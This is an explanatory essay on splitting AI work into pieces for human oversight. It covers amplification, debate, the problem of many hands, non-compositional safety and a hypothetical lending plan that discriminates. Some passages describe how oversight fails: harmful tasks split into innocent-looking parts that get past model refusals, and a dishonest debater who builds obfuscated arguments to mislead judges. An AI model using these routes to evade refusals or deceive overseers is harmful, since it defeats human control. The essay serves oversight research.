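# Distributed responsibility and emergent harm when AI work is split up for human oversight

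## Splitting AI work for human checking, and the problem of many hands

Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller pieces that people or machines can do or check separately. AI safety researchers have proposed it as a way for people to keep control of AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for anyone to judge as a whole. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a bridge design is sound may well be able to check one load calculation in it, and a hundred such people, each checking a different calculation, might together be able to vouch for the bridge.

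It is not obvious that they could. Ministries and engineering firms have long divided work among many people, which can create what political theorists call the problem of many hands, where it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any one member responsible for it. If each reviewer sees only one small piece of an AI system's work, a scheme meant as a safeguard could reproduce that problem.

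### Work too large to judge

Many methods of steering an AI model rely on human feedback. A person rates the model's output, and training shifts the model towards output similar to what rated well. These methods depend on the overseer, meaning the person, or a system acting for a person, who approves or rejects the work. If the model knows more than the overseer, or produces more than the overseer can read, the overseer begins to reward work that only looks good.

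Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term scalable oversight for supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, even when a model has knowledge that people lack or is acting to mislead them. Their experiment tested people who were short of either knowledge or time. One group answered exam questions that require specialised learning, and another had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes fifteen to thirty minutes to read. Both could question a chat model that often made mistakes. With its help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per task. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 AI safety course session, adds that the participants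 were highly confident in some of their false answers.

Those participants had help, but each still faced the entire problem. Decomposition instead divides the problem into smaller parts. It relies on the assumption that a person who cannot perform or judge a whole task can still, given a part of it, recognise the smaller components of that part. OpenAI's researchers stated this assumption in an early account of the idea, quoted in *AGISF Week 4*.

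The arrangement is like an upside-down tree, with the root task, which is what the user wants, at the top. The root task is split into pieces, each made up of a subtask and the work produced for it. A piece that is still too large is split again, until the pieces at the bottom are small enough for one person to check in a sitting. A reviewer at the bottom receives the wording of one subtask and the work on it, and returns a verdict. The reviewer does not receive the neighbouring pieces and may never learn what the root task was. As the work moves back up the tree, a combining step at every fork joins the finished pieces into one result, which becomes a piece for the fork above.

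### Where the tree came from

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. *AGISF Week 4* explains it with a question in theoretical physics that a layperson could not answer in fifteen minutes. In the example, that person has a hundred assistants, each with average knowledge and fifteen minutes to work before reporting back, and each assistant has a hundred assistants too. The bottom row supplies 10,000 people and 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. In the full proposal, AI models replace the human assistants. Distillation then trains a new model to produce directly what the whole tree produced slowly, and that model becomes the assistant in the next round. The strain falls on the person at the top, who has nine seconds for each of the hundred reports if they also keep to fifteen minutes.

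The course summary treats it as an open question whether agents who do not know the big picture can solve a hard problem by combining small, mostly context-free contributions. It also lists a condition that matters more for safety: amplification must preserve alignment. This means that a tree of well-meaning assistants must behave, as a whole, the way one well-meaning assistant would, but the tree's design does not guarantee that it will.

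In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate a piece of work, so that its predictions can replace their ratings during training. When the work becomes too hard to rate unaided, people use assistant models to help them, having trained those assistants by the same method on the easier task of helping. Bowman and colleagues group this method with amplification. OpenAI's 2021 book-summarising system illustrates the approach. A model summarised a book page by page, then summarised the joined summaries, and so on up to the whole book, while people judged the top-level summary by reading the model's chapter summaries instead of the text. This saved them a great deal of reading, but they did not see anything that the chapter summaries had left out.

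Process supervision, or step-by-step supervision, splits a line of reasoning into a sequence of steps, and an overseer judges each one separately. Under outcome supervision, the overseer looks at the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in 2022 for supervising the reasoning steps, in a system built from steps that people can follow, because training on final answers alone can leave the reasoning opaque.

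In the agent systems of 2026, which carry out tasks with little human direction, the tree serves to get work done as much as to check it. An orchestrator agent plans the job, hands subtasks to sub-agents and assembles what they return. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of the sub-agents' reasoning, while each sub-agent controls its own operation but cannot see the wider context. The orchestrator has already divided the work by the time a human overseer examines it, and may not have divided it the way a reviewer would have wanted.

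### Many hands in government and in computing

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands while writing about public officials. Philosophers debating "dirty hands", the question of whether public life sometimes obliges an official to do wrong, had pictured a solitary leader agonising over a choice. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, pointed out that modern governments seldom work like that, because many officials contribute to a policy in many ways. The reprinted essay, *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), says it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who among them is morally responsible for the policy's results.

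Thompson thought that the two usual responses distort responsibility. The hierarchical response holds the person at the top responsible for everything below, while the collective response holds the organisation responsible as a body. Decades later, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) remarked that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that this ritual often cuts short the search for the people who contributed to the failure. Blaming only the organisation treats its members as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

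According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, the chain of command eases the many-hands problem in human organisations, and systems of many AI agents have nothing similar to ease it. This contrast probably overstates how much the chain of command helps. It determines who resigns, but on Thompson's account it does much less to establish who was at fault.

Thompson's own answer was to hold individuals responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These criteria apply to more people in an organisation than they first seem to. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular individuals did cause the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive who did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure can still be responsible,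 because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and guard against them. Thompson conceded, however, that the harm can be larger than everyone's due shares of blame put together.

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing, as the first of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she saw it operating. First, companies produce software in settings where no single person answers for all the decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of modules from elsewhere. Third, finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable or incompatible. Fourth, software runs on hardware, so investigators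 may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them caused a failure. Nissenbaum argued that the most visible causes of a mishap often lie far from where anyone made a decision.

Machine learning adds to the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues describe how different people frame the problem, choose the data, train the model, select the best-performing version and monitor it after release. Bias can enter with the choice of data and grow during model selection, even though nobody at either stage intended it. Developers also build on pre-trained models from other companies, which many people worked on too.

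### Hard to find, or not there at all

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly than Thompson does. In their book on the subject, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals morally responsible. In Thompson's version, somebody may well be responsible, and the difficulty is identifying that person.

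For divided AI work this matters in practice. Better records of which agent or employee did what would help with a culprit who is merely hidden, and Cooper and colleagues do regard the tracing of harms through a machine-learning system as a technical challenge that people can meet. Perfect records would not supply a culprit where none exists. A teaching example from a Dutch university, TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, shows how innocent such a case can be. A designer develops a promising new material for firefighters' outfits; a fire brigade's director has hired the designer; another employee has the job of cleaning the outfits. On contact with washing powder the material turns carcinogenic, and a cleaner dies. One could reconstruct every decision in that story and still find no one to blame. (Theorists who study outcomes for which none of the contributors is responsible call them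 responsibility voids.)

The definition also leaves open whose hands to count. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since both play a causal part but intend nothing. On that view, the group includes only the people who designed, deployed and reviewed the sub-agents in an AI system, not the sub-agents themselves. According to *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the apparent gap in responsibility that AI systems open up either reduces to the ordinary problem of many hands among individual humans or obliges us to accept that collectives can be responsible agents in their own right. Either way, people were already asking these questions about ministries and firms.

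Van de Poel and colleagues separate five senses in which a person can be responsible. Two of them look forward, to what the person should do:

- **Obligation**: the person ought to see to it that some state of affairs comes about.
- **Virtue**: the person takes on obligations voluntarily, and with judgement, in the face of competing demands.

The other three look back, at something that has already happened:

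- **Accountability**: the person has to explain what happened and answer for it.
- **Blameworthiness**: the person deserves blame for it.
- **Liability**: the person has to put it right, usually by paying.

Each sense of responsibility has its own version of the problem of many hands, and an organisation can have one without another. For example, a firm's insurer may pay every claim even though no employee deserves blame.

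Wrongdoing connects the forward-looking and backward-looking senses of responsibility. *The Food Warden*, a study of how to distribute responsibilities in synthetic biology, explains that people deserve blame only if they have done something wrong, and that one way to do wrong is to fail in a responsibility they already had. The study also borrows a distinction between a duty, which prescribes a particular action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. Decomposition works very well for assigning duties. "Check this piece against these criteria" is a clear duty, and a conscientious reviewer can fulfill it completely. But if nobody is also responsible for ensuring that the whole does no harm, everyone can fulfill their duties and the harm can still happen without anyone having done wrong.

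### A lending plan in four pieces

In a hypothetical case, a bank asks an AI system for a plan to increase its lending profits. The system divides the task into four pieces, and four reviewers each approve one piece without seeing the others.

The advertising reviewer approves a move to the channels where each response costs least. These are local radio stations and websites whose audience comes mainly from one ethnic group, and the advertisements direct people to independent brokers. The risk-pricing reviewer approves a higher interest rate on loans that come through brokers, because the bank's records show more defaults on them. The broker-commissions reviewer approves paying brokers more for loans at higher rates, because those loans earn the bank more. The fourth reviewer, working from a table of turnover and running costs, approves closing the branches with the least business. Most of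 those branches are in neighbourhoods where the same ethnic group lives.

A borrower from that group hears an advertisement on the radio, finds that her branch has closed and goes to a broker. She pays the surcharge on broker loans, and the broker has a reason to sell her the most expensive loan available. A borrower across town with the same income and credit record walks into an open branch and gets the ordinary rate. Together the four decisions steer more expensive loans to one ethnic group, yet ethnicity appears in none of them, and each has a business reason that its reviewer could check and find correct. The harm is emergent, meaning that it comes from the combination of the pieces and is not visible in any piece alone.

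It is reasonable to hold the bank responsible, because it set the aim, takes the profit and could have ordered a check of the whole plan. The reviewers have a strong excuse, because each contributed without knowing about the other three pieces. On Thompson's criteria, though, their excuses are not equally strong. A professional reviewer of commissions ought to know that brokers who earn more from expensive loans tend to sell them, and a competent reviewer would guard against this. So the third reviewer may deserve some blame for higher prices in general. Blaming that reviewer for discrimination would be hard to justify, because it depended on a map and an audience survey that only other people had reason to look at.

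### Seeing the harm and owning it

At the bank, nobody could have noticed before the plan went ahead that the combination would do harm. Also, nobody in particular was obliged to prevent such a harm or would have to answer for it afterwards. These are separate failures, because a small change to the story could fix either one without fixing the other.

Suppose an analyst in another department maps loan prices by neighbourhood and sees the pattern at once. The analyst has no say over the lending plan, was not asked to review it and has no usual person to report the finding to, so the harm has been seen but nobody is responsible for it. Or suppose the bank appoints a lending director who signs for the entire plan and accepts responsibility in writing for its effects on customers. On the day of signing, the director has only four approvals and a one-page summary to go by, and cannot see the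 harm from them. Thompson found the same mismatch in the history of failed organisations, where people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and people with the power may not have known. The same mismatch exists in software among the orchestrator and sub-agents of 2026, with authority in one place and working knowledge in another.

The remedies therefore differ. Showing each reviewer the whole plan might let one of them see the harm, though experiments are needed to test whether reviewers, or the people who combine the parts, actually do. Seeing the whole plan would not make any reviewer responsible for stopping it. Naming a responsible director gives someone that job but no additional information. It can also be unjust if the director turns out to be there mainly to take the blame for a failure that no one in that position could have prevented.

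Seeing a harm and being responsible for it are linked, because people are often not to blame for a harm they did not see. Other kinds of responsibility depend less on seeing the harm. The director can have an obligation to look for harms that are not yet visible, and the bank can owe compensation for a harm that nobody foresaw. People can also be to blame for an unseen harm if their ignorance was itself a fault, as it would be if the director had never asked who checks the four pieces against each other.

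An obvious way to join the two is to give the obligation to whoever is best placed to see the harm and prevent it. Van de Poel and colleagues mention this as one way a person can acquire a forward-looking responsibility. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, even if only consequences matter, being best placed does not settle who should act, because the best-placed person may have something more valuable to do. At the bank, the reviewer of risk pricing probably has the data to find the pattern, but finding it would take time away from the pricing model, which no one else is checking.

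## How a harmful whole can be built from acceptable pieces

All four reviewers at the bank judged their own piece correctly, and the lending plan still discriminated. This kind of failure cannot happen with a compositional property, which the whole is certain to have whenever every part has it. For example, if every chapter of a report is in English, the report is in English, and nobody has to read it through to be sure. Brevity is not compositional, because forty short chapters make a long book.

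Safety is often not compositional, meaning that a whole can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that this can happen when AI agents that are safe alone are put together. They credit McCullough with an earlier result in computer security, which showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. Reviewers can confirm a compositional property one piece at a time. They cannot do this for a global constraint such as "do not discriminate", because it applies to the whole result and no single piece can guarantee it.

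### Accumulation, interaction and omission

Acceptable pieces can cause harm by accumulation when their total exceeds a safe limit. For example, someone with a heavy cold might take a tablet for the headache, a hot drink for the throat and a capsule to help with sleep. Each contains a permitted dose of paracetamol, but the three together can exceed the daily limit.

Harm can also come from the way pieces interact. Bleach and ammonia can each clean a bathroom, but mixing them produces toxic gas. Neither bottle contains any of the gas, so adding up their contents would not reveal the danger. The bank's plan is mostly a case of interaction, since paying brokers more for expensive loans matters far more once the advertising sends one group of customers to brokers.

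Harm by omission occurs when the whole lacks something that no piece was supposed to include. For example, two friends divide the packing for a mountain walk, one taking the tent and the other the food. Both check their own bags carefully, but neither brings a map. Someone inspecting either bag would find nothing wrong with it, because neither friend was assigned the map.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes office versions of accumulation and omission. The cases are invented and the paper reports no experiment, but the mechanisms are easy to recognise. In one case of accumulation, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each under the $100 limit, and spends $270 that day. In another, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000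 of recent losses. The software checks an account when its losses are $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the check is not repeated. In the omission case, an insurance application contains five facts that together call for caution. Three agents summarise the file in turn, each accurately reflecting the version it received, but the underwriter who approves the account sees only one of the five facts.

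Each case needs a different fix. The purchasing agent needs a running total, which nobody was keeping. The insurer already has the right check and needs to repeat it once the figures are final. The underwriter needs the original application, because comparing each summary with the one before it will reveal nothing wrong.

Kurady and colleagues also describe a case that bears on who is responsible for the harm. Accounts with three or more irregularities must go to a senior underwriter, and this account has four. One agent merges two of them as duplicates, leaving three. Another agent judges one of the rest immaterial, leaving two, so the account never reaches the senior underwriter. The second agent's decision brought the count below three, but the first agent's would have done so if they had worked in the opposite order. Blaming whichever agent brought the count below three would therefore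 make blame depend on an accident of scheduling.

### What separate approvals let through

Better reviewers would not solve this. Suppose a whole consists of n pieces, and let A_i be the set of versions of piece i that reviewer i would accept. The reviewers do not communicate, and the whole goes ahead exactly when all of them approve. The wholes that go ahead are then all the combinations of one member from each of the sets A_1 to A_n. This set of combinations is called the product A_1 × ... × A_n.

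Let S be the set of safe wholes. To stop every harmful whole and pass every safe one, the product of the sets of pieces the reviewers accept must both lie inside S and contain it. The product must therefore equal S, which is possible only if S is itself a product. If it is not, the reviewers must pass some harmful wholes or reject some safe ones, however well they judge their own pieces.

S is a product exactly when swapping one piece between any two safe wholes always gives two safe wholes. For example, a whole might consist of two non-negative quantities and be safe when they sum to at most 10. Then (1, 9) and (9, 1) are both safe, but swapping their first quantities gives (9, 9), which sums to 18. Reviewers who would accept both safe wholes must each be willing to accept a 9, so they will also accept (9, 9).

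Each reviewer could reject any number above a fixed cap. Caps of 10 allow every safe pair, but also the harmful pair (9, 9). Caps of 5 are safe, because two numbers of at most 5 cannot sum to more than 10, but they block the harmless pair (8, 1). Caps of 8 and 2 would allow (8, 1) but block (4, 4), which is also harmless. A more elaborate rule would not help. If the largest number one reviewer accepts is 6, the other must already allow for a 6, so accepting everything below 6 adds no risk.

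On a graph, the safe pairs fill a triangle with an area of 50. Each pair of safe caps allows a rectangle inside that triangle. The largest such rectangle is a square with sides of 5 and an area of 25, so the best safe caps allow only half of the safe pairs. With n pieces, the safe region has a volume of 10^n/n!, and the best safe caps, of 10/n each, allow a volume of (10/n)^n. The share they allow is n!/n^n, which falls quickly as n grows. Caps of 10 are too loose instead, since only 1/n! of the volume they allow is safe.

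| Number of pieces | Share of the safe region that the best safe caps keep | Share of what caps of 10 let through that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.00003% |

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves the simplest case for AI agents that share a budget. If the budget is 10 units, two agents can each make a valid purchase of 6 and together spend 12. Heng offers two repairs. The first gives each agent a quota, with the quotas summing to the budget. Quotas work like the safe caps and have the same drawback, that an agent cannot use what another leaves unspent. The second uses a central ledger to check the total before any purchase goes through.

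### What the argument assumes

The percentages measure volume, which assumes that all safe wholes are equally likely, but in real work they seldom are. If ten agents share a budget of 10 and each usually needs about half a unit, a cap of 1 on each agent will rarely constrain them, even though the caps exclude more than 99.9% of the safe region.

They also depend on the constraint being a sum. Suppose two engineers must use the same units. Their work is safe if both use metric or both use imperial, but not if they mix the two, so the safe set is again not a product. A rule that everyone uses metric excludes half of the safe combinations, but almost nothing is lost because nobody needed the other half. Divided checking loses much only when the safe combinations it excludes were worth having.

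The most important assumption is that the reviewers do not communicate. If the reviewer of the earlier piece reports "8 used", the reviewer of the later piece can set a cap of 2. This number is enough for them to accept every safe pair and no harmful one. For a sum, then, the problem comes from checking the pieces without passing information between checks, not from dividing the work.

Passing information on may not be enough if nobody has to act on it. Heng ran a team of AI agents with a joint limit of 20 commands, and the team exceeded it in all five trials. When the agents could see the running count, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five. They stayed within it only when the software around them kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five trials are few, but the result fits the distinction between seeing a harm and being responsible for preventing it, since no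 agent had the job of keeping the team under the limit.

A more capable reviewer does no better without the missing information. A reviewer looking at an 8 cannot know whether the other piece is a 1 or a 9, and the correct verdict depends on which it is. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) contains a proof of this for any checker with only local information, since a harmful sequence of actions and a safe one can look identical to it. Heng adds that if k situations look the same and each requires a different action, no method can guarantee a better than one in k chance of choosing correctly. In an experiment with three such situations, a language model solved 40 out of 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. It solved between 12 and 17 when the event was hidden, about what guessing would achieve, and neither longer reasoning nor majority voting made a significant difference.

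### Contracts between pieces

Software engineers have long had to join parts written by different people, and their standard method is the assume-guarantee contract. The contract states what a piece requires from its surroundings and what it guarantees if those requirements are met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent requires valid information about the authorised limit and guarantees that it will never refund more than that. To join two pieces, an engineer checks that the guarantees of one meet the requirements of the next. If every join passes this check, and the guarantees together imply the property the whole should have, nobody has to examine the whole directly.

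A contract can also supply the number that the isolated reviewers lacked. It can assume that the later piece will be given the amount the earlier piece has used, and require the later piece to use no more than what remains. This allows (8, 1) but not (9, 9).

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot that visits residents in a care home. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, and guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms. A second layer relies on that guarantee, checks the surroundings, and guarantees that the robot will act only in conditions for which it has a certificate. A third layer controls movement and guarantees that the robot will avoid collisions in those conditions. Each guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true,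 so the guarantee against collisions fails if the corridor is darker than the certificate allows.

All of this needs a precise statement of what the whole must do, a way to divide it into requirements for each piece, and a test of whether each piece met its requirement. For many harms that people care about, these are missing. To write contracts against discrimination, the bank would have to decide how large a gap in loan prices between ethnic groups to permit, and give each piece a share of that gap. But the commission scheme adds much more to the gap if one group uses brokers more than the others, so its share is unknown until someone has looked at the advertising and the branch closures. A rule against using a customer's ethnicity would be much easier to write, but it would not have prevented the discrimination, because all four pieces would have complied with it.

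Vague standards also make it hard to say how badly a piece has violated its guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, which requires a measure of the distance between what happened and what should have happened. They know of no adequate measure for the meaning of a plan in words, though such measures exist for time and speed.

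Translating a policy into formal terms can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on one planning benchmark 96% of the formal descriptions that models wrote were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The lower figure is GPT-4o's, and the models of late 2026 probably do much better. The translations are still hard to check, because a new field has no trusted formal version to compare them with, and a proof about a formula doesn't show whether the formula matches the policy. Kurady and colleagues see a related danger when one language model interprets a written standard and another checks the interpretation. If both reason alike, they may make the same mistake, and the check would miss it.

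### Which guarantees combine for AI agents

Guarantees combine best when the pieces they cover have little to do with each other. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proves that safety monitors can run side by side without losing any guarantees if no two watch the same kind of event, as when one covers payments and another covers file deletion. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees for separate software modules under conditions that include isolation, and leaves shared resources to more general methods. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists sufficient conditions for security guarantees to survive in pipelines where each agent hands work to the next. One condition is that no agent gains authority along the way without a separate, authenticated grant.

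These results are useful, but they apply to fairly tidy systems. When pieces overlap, overseers might have reviewers compare notes in pairs. Heng uses database theory to say when this is enough. If the overlaps form a tree, agreement within every pair guarantees that the pieces fit together, but if they form a loop, it may not. Suppose meeting A must be on the same day as meeting B, B on the same day as C, and A on a different day from C. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but all three cannot. Larger groups of reviewers do not solve the problem in general, because for any number k, some sets of requirements can be met k at a time but not all together. Having an orchestrator hand out the work along a tree is not enough either, since pieces at the ends of different branches may still depend on the same fact.

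*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest example of harm by interaction, in which one agent has capability u_1, another has u_2, and having both unlocks a forbidden capability f. For example, an agent that can read medical records and another that can post to a public website might each be safe alone but unsafe together. Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves it safe, but merging two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. Spera therefore proposes listing the smallest dangerous combinations in advance and rejecting any team whose joint capabilities include one of them. This test is quick once the list exists, but compiling the list can be very slow and requires knowing which capabilities unlock which others. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once, which suggests that such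 dependencies are common, though most of them are presumably harmless.

Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved agents cannot separate safe combinations from dangerous ones either. In their construction, some agents only send a number, and others run a dangerous program only if they receive one particular number. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that permits both pairs must contain all four agents. That list also permits the dangerous pair of sender 1 and receiver 1, through the same swap that produced (9, 9).

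Checking whether a whole team of AI agents is safe can take far more computation than checking each agent separately. Franco and Gershenson describe teams in which each agent can be checked completely in a fixed time, but deciding whether the team is safe is PSPACE-hard. In the worst case, the time that every known method needs for such problems grows extremely quickly as the team grows. The proof doesn't show how often real teams come close to this worst case. Franco and Gershenson also cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks that arrived whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the experimenters split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and sent each part in a separate session.

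The protocols that agents use to exchange messages and call tools are a more ordinary example. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) tests eight combinations of them by model checking, which searches the states a simplified model of a system can reach. Of 43 security requirements that crossed the boundary between protocols, 30 failed. The most critical logic was often in the software that joins two protocols. This is another case of omission, because neither protocol's security rules usually cover that software.

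### Pipelines whose parts fail together

A contract protects only against the harms it specifies. Even for those harms, an overseer needs to know how often all the agents in a pipeline keep their contracts at once. The usual method is to multiply the agents' individual success rates, so two agents that each keep their contracts 90% of the time have a combined rate of 81%. This is correct only if their failures are independent.

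Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested that condition with two copies of the same small model, one handing work to the other, on 6,000 retail and finance tasks that ordinary code could score. The copies failed on 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. When at least one copy failed, both did 90% of the time. Replacing one copy with another company's model reduced that figure only to 79%, perhaps because some tasks are hard for any small model.

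Shared failures can help or do harm, depending on the second agent's role. If a task needs both agents to succeed, shared failures help because they leave more tasks free of any failure. Both copies succeeded on 60% of the tasks, while multiplying their success rates predicts 38%. Shared failures do harm when the second agent is a backup, because it tends to fail on the same tasks as the first. Multiplying the failure rates then makes the arrangement look much safer than it is.

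Without information about how agents' failures overlap, an overseer often cannot guarantee that all the agents will ever succeed on the same task. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, each might fail on a different quarter, leaving every task with one failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by recording which agents succeed together. For one group of four agents on 717 tasks, data on single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four succeed together on at least 25% of tasks. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41%, while the observed rate was 53%. The guarantee holds only for the same models, arrangement and mix of tasks. It also requires someone to run the agents on the same tasks and compare their results, which a reviewer who sees only one piece cannot do.

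## Whether the person who combines the pieces can see the harm

A defender of task decomposition can reasonably reply that every tree has a combining step, where a person can do more than approve or reject one piece. The swap that let (9, 9) through depended on reviewers who exchanged no information, but whoever combines the pieces receives all the reports, can notice that something looks odd, and can send a new question back down the tree. At the bank, a lending director could ask who listens to the radio stations and where the closing branches are, and the two answers together would expose the problem.

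Some oversight schemes already include questions of this kind. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters and found that a dishonest one could make a series of correct claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater could challenge only one claim at a time, and each claim was true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims support together, and let the honest debater challenge that. They also let each side question a saved copy of its opponent that does not know which part of the argument is in dispute and so cannot tailor its answers to the dispute.

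At the bank, the director would first have to think to ask about the stations' audience, even though the advertising report doesn't mention ethnicity. Someone would then have to know or find the answer and give it to the director in a form that could be compared with the list of branch closures.

Summaries make the harm harder to see. The advertising reviewer had an audience survey but was asked to find the channels with the lowest cost per response. Anyone summarising that work would keep the costs and leave out the ethnic make-up of the audience, which is irrelevant to that task. It matters only in combination with the other three pieces, which the summariser has not seen. Even an honest and careful summary can therefore omit the decisive fact, and a more skilful summariser would probably omit it too.

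The number of combinations soon becomes too large for the director to ask about each one. Four pieces make six pairs, but a hundred reports, as in the physics example of iterated amplification, make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At nine seconds a pair, the person at the top would need more than twelve hours to check the pairs alone. An experienced director would skip most of them and ask about the neighbourhoods first, because lenders have discriminated in that way before. The combining step is therefore likely to work much better for familiar harms than for new ones.

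### Judging a film review one step at a time

In January 2020 the research organisation Ought reported an experiment on whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that could be true or false, provided the expert was at least 90% sure of the answer. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then used subclaims and short quotations to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

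Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations. Others had to assume the subclaims were true and judge whether the main claim followed, so they were in roughly the same position as someone who combines the pieces. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

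Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 they saw subclaims as well. Depth 2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average. For each depth, Ought chose the pass mark that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 below include two more arguments.

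| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 (subclaims as well) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Seeing some evidence helped only modestly, since rejecting every claim would have given 51% correct verdicts. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to mean much. Ought also chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and two other settings at depth 2 gave only 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

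Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote both the claims and the arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some depth-2 judges had more text to read than depth-1 judges. Some people judged several steps of the same argument, which could have given them context they were not supposed to have, although Ought excluded the judgments of those who said this had happened.

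In one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the claim, but the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations, so the expert had no way to point out the gap in the evidence.

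In another case, the claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look reasonable. Other remarks in the review suggest that they are immature adults, and one is a college graduate. But these remarks were scattered through the text, and a rebuttal could be only about 200 characters long. As with the bank's audience survey, somebody had read the decisive information, but it did not fit into what the judge received.

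Ought's judges could not ask questions, so the experiment does not show how much they could have learned through persistent questioning. The experiment is also old, and the models of late 2026 would probably judge single steps more consistently than Ought's participants did. But they would be no better at using a sentence they had not seen.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Debate can help when a person doesn't know what to ask, because an opponent with an incentive to find flaws chooses the questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI cites the documentation of a software library, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.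 A person can settle the dispute by checking the version, without reading the rest of the code.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one whose conclusion both sides know is false even though neither can locate the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose that N is the product of two very large primes. Quick tests can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, and no published method finds the factors of a large enough N in a practical time. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. To support this, the debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of the ten claims is false. The opponent knows this but has only a one in ten chance of picking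 the right range. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten more, and the opponent has to pick again. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the right range every time is one in a million. Cross-examining the dishonest debater does not help, because the debater does not know where the factor is either.

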